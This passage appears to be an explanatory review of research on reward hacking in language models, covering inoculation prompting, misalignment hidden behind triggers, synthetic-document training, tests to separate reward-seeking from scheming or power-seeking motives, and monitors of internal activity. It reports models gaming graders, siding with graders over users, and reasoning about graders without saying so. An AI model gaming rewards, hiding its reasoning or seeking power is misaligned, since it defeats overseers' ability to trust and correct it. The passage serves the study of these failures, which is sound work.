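In another, less favourable replication in 2026, Satvik Golechha, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found some misalignment after reward hacking but no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, since other work from 2026 found that a prompt's specificity can matter. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also raises the concern that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind triggers in the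 context. If so, a model might pass the usual tests but misbehave when its situation resembles training.

### Beliefs that don't reach the motives

Developers can add a permissive prompt only to training they control, so Jose and Stastny asked whether they could give a model the same idea in advance. They first trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws, then on the exploitable problems without a permissive prompt.

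The documents seemed to work, since the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its four runs had overall scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The documents also made it learn to cheat sooner, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because once the model cheats successfully on every attempt at a problem, the attempts all earn the same reward and it stops learning from them.

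In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents said that models which hack their rewards tend to judge actions by their consequences. After reward hacking, the model gave more consequence-based answers to moral questions. Reward hacking without the documents had not had this effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but have trouble replacing an old one. The model had presumably learned from far more text that cheating goes with bad character, and the new documents may even have strengthened that link by bringing up the subject so often. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is simplified and that more or better documents might succeed.

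This matters for the o3 results, which depend on the same kind of training. The beliefs in Højmark's experiments were mostly new, such as a grader's preference about quotation marks, and the team measured their effect on behaviour without further training. If the documents had failed to change the models' beliefs, the gap should have been close to zero. A large gap is hard to explain by shallow beliefs alone, but a small one might mean only that the documents didn't change the models' beliefs much.

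### Observations that could separate the motives

In CoinRun, researchers could correct the agents by moving the coin, because running to the end then stopped earning reward. No such change would correct a system that seeks reward and predicts its grader accurately, because that system goes wherever the reward is, which is always where the designers put the coin. Training therefore does not favour a system that wants coins over one that seeks reward, and it favours the reward-seeker if the grader makes mistakes.

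To tell them apart, researchers have to create situations in which the motives recommend different actions:

| What the system wants | A familiar cue separates from the reward | The grader and the users want opposite things | A believable offer to maximise its own reward, with retraining to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended objective | Ignores the cue | Follows the users | Declines |
| Things that accompanied reward in training | Follows the cue | Follows old habits | Probably ignores the offer |
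| Reward now | Ignores the cue | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| Influence in deployment | Ignores the cue if following it would risk its place | Follows whichever keeps it in use | Declines |
| Long-term power | As above | As above | Declines |

These predictions are for well-informed systems with a single motive. One result rarely identifies that motive, since a system could decline the offer because it wants what its designers want or because it wants to keep its position. The late version of o3 followed the grader, which is evidence against the first two rows for that model in those tasks but could fit any of the last three. An influence-seeker and a schemer differ mainly in how far ahead they look, so they might act alike until they had a chance to gain long-term power. Giving a system a real chance at such power to test this would be dangerous.

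A model's written reasoning can help show which goals it has learned, but its reasoning and actions don't always match. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 discussed their graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model that writes about getting a high score may also mean only that it wants to do well.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.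 The representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, but we can't tell from this experiment whether the model pursued reward for its own sake.
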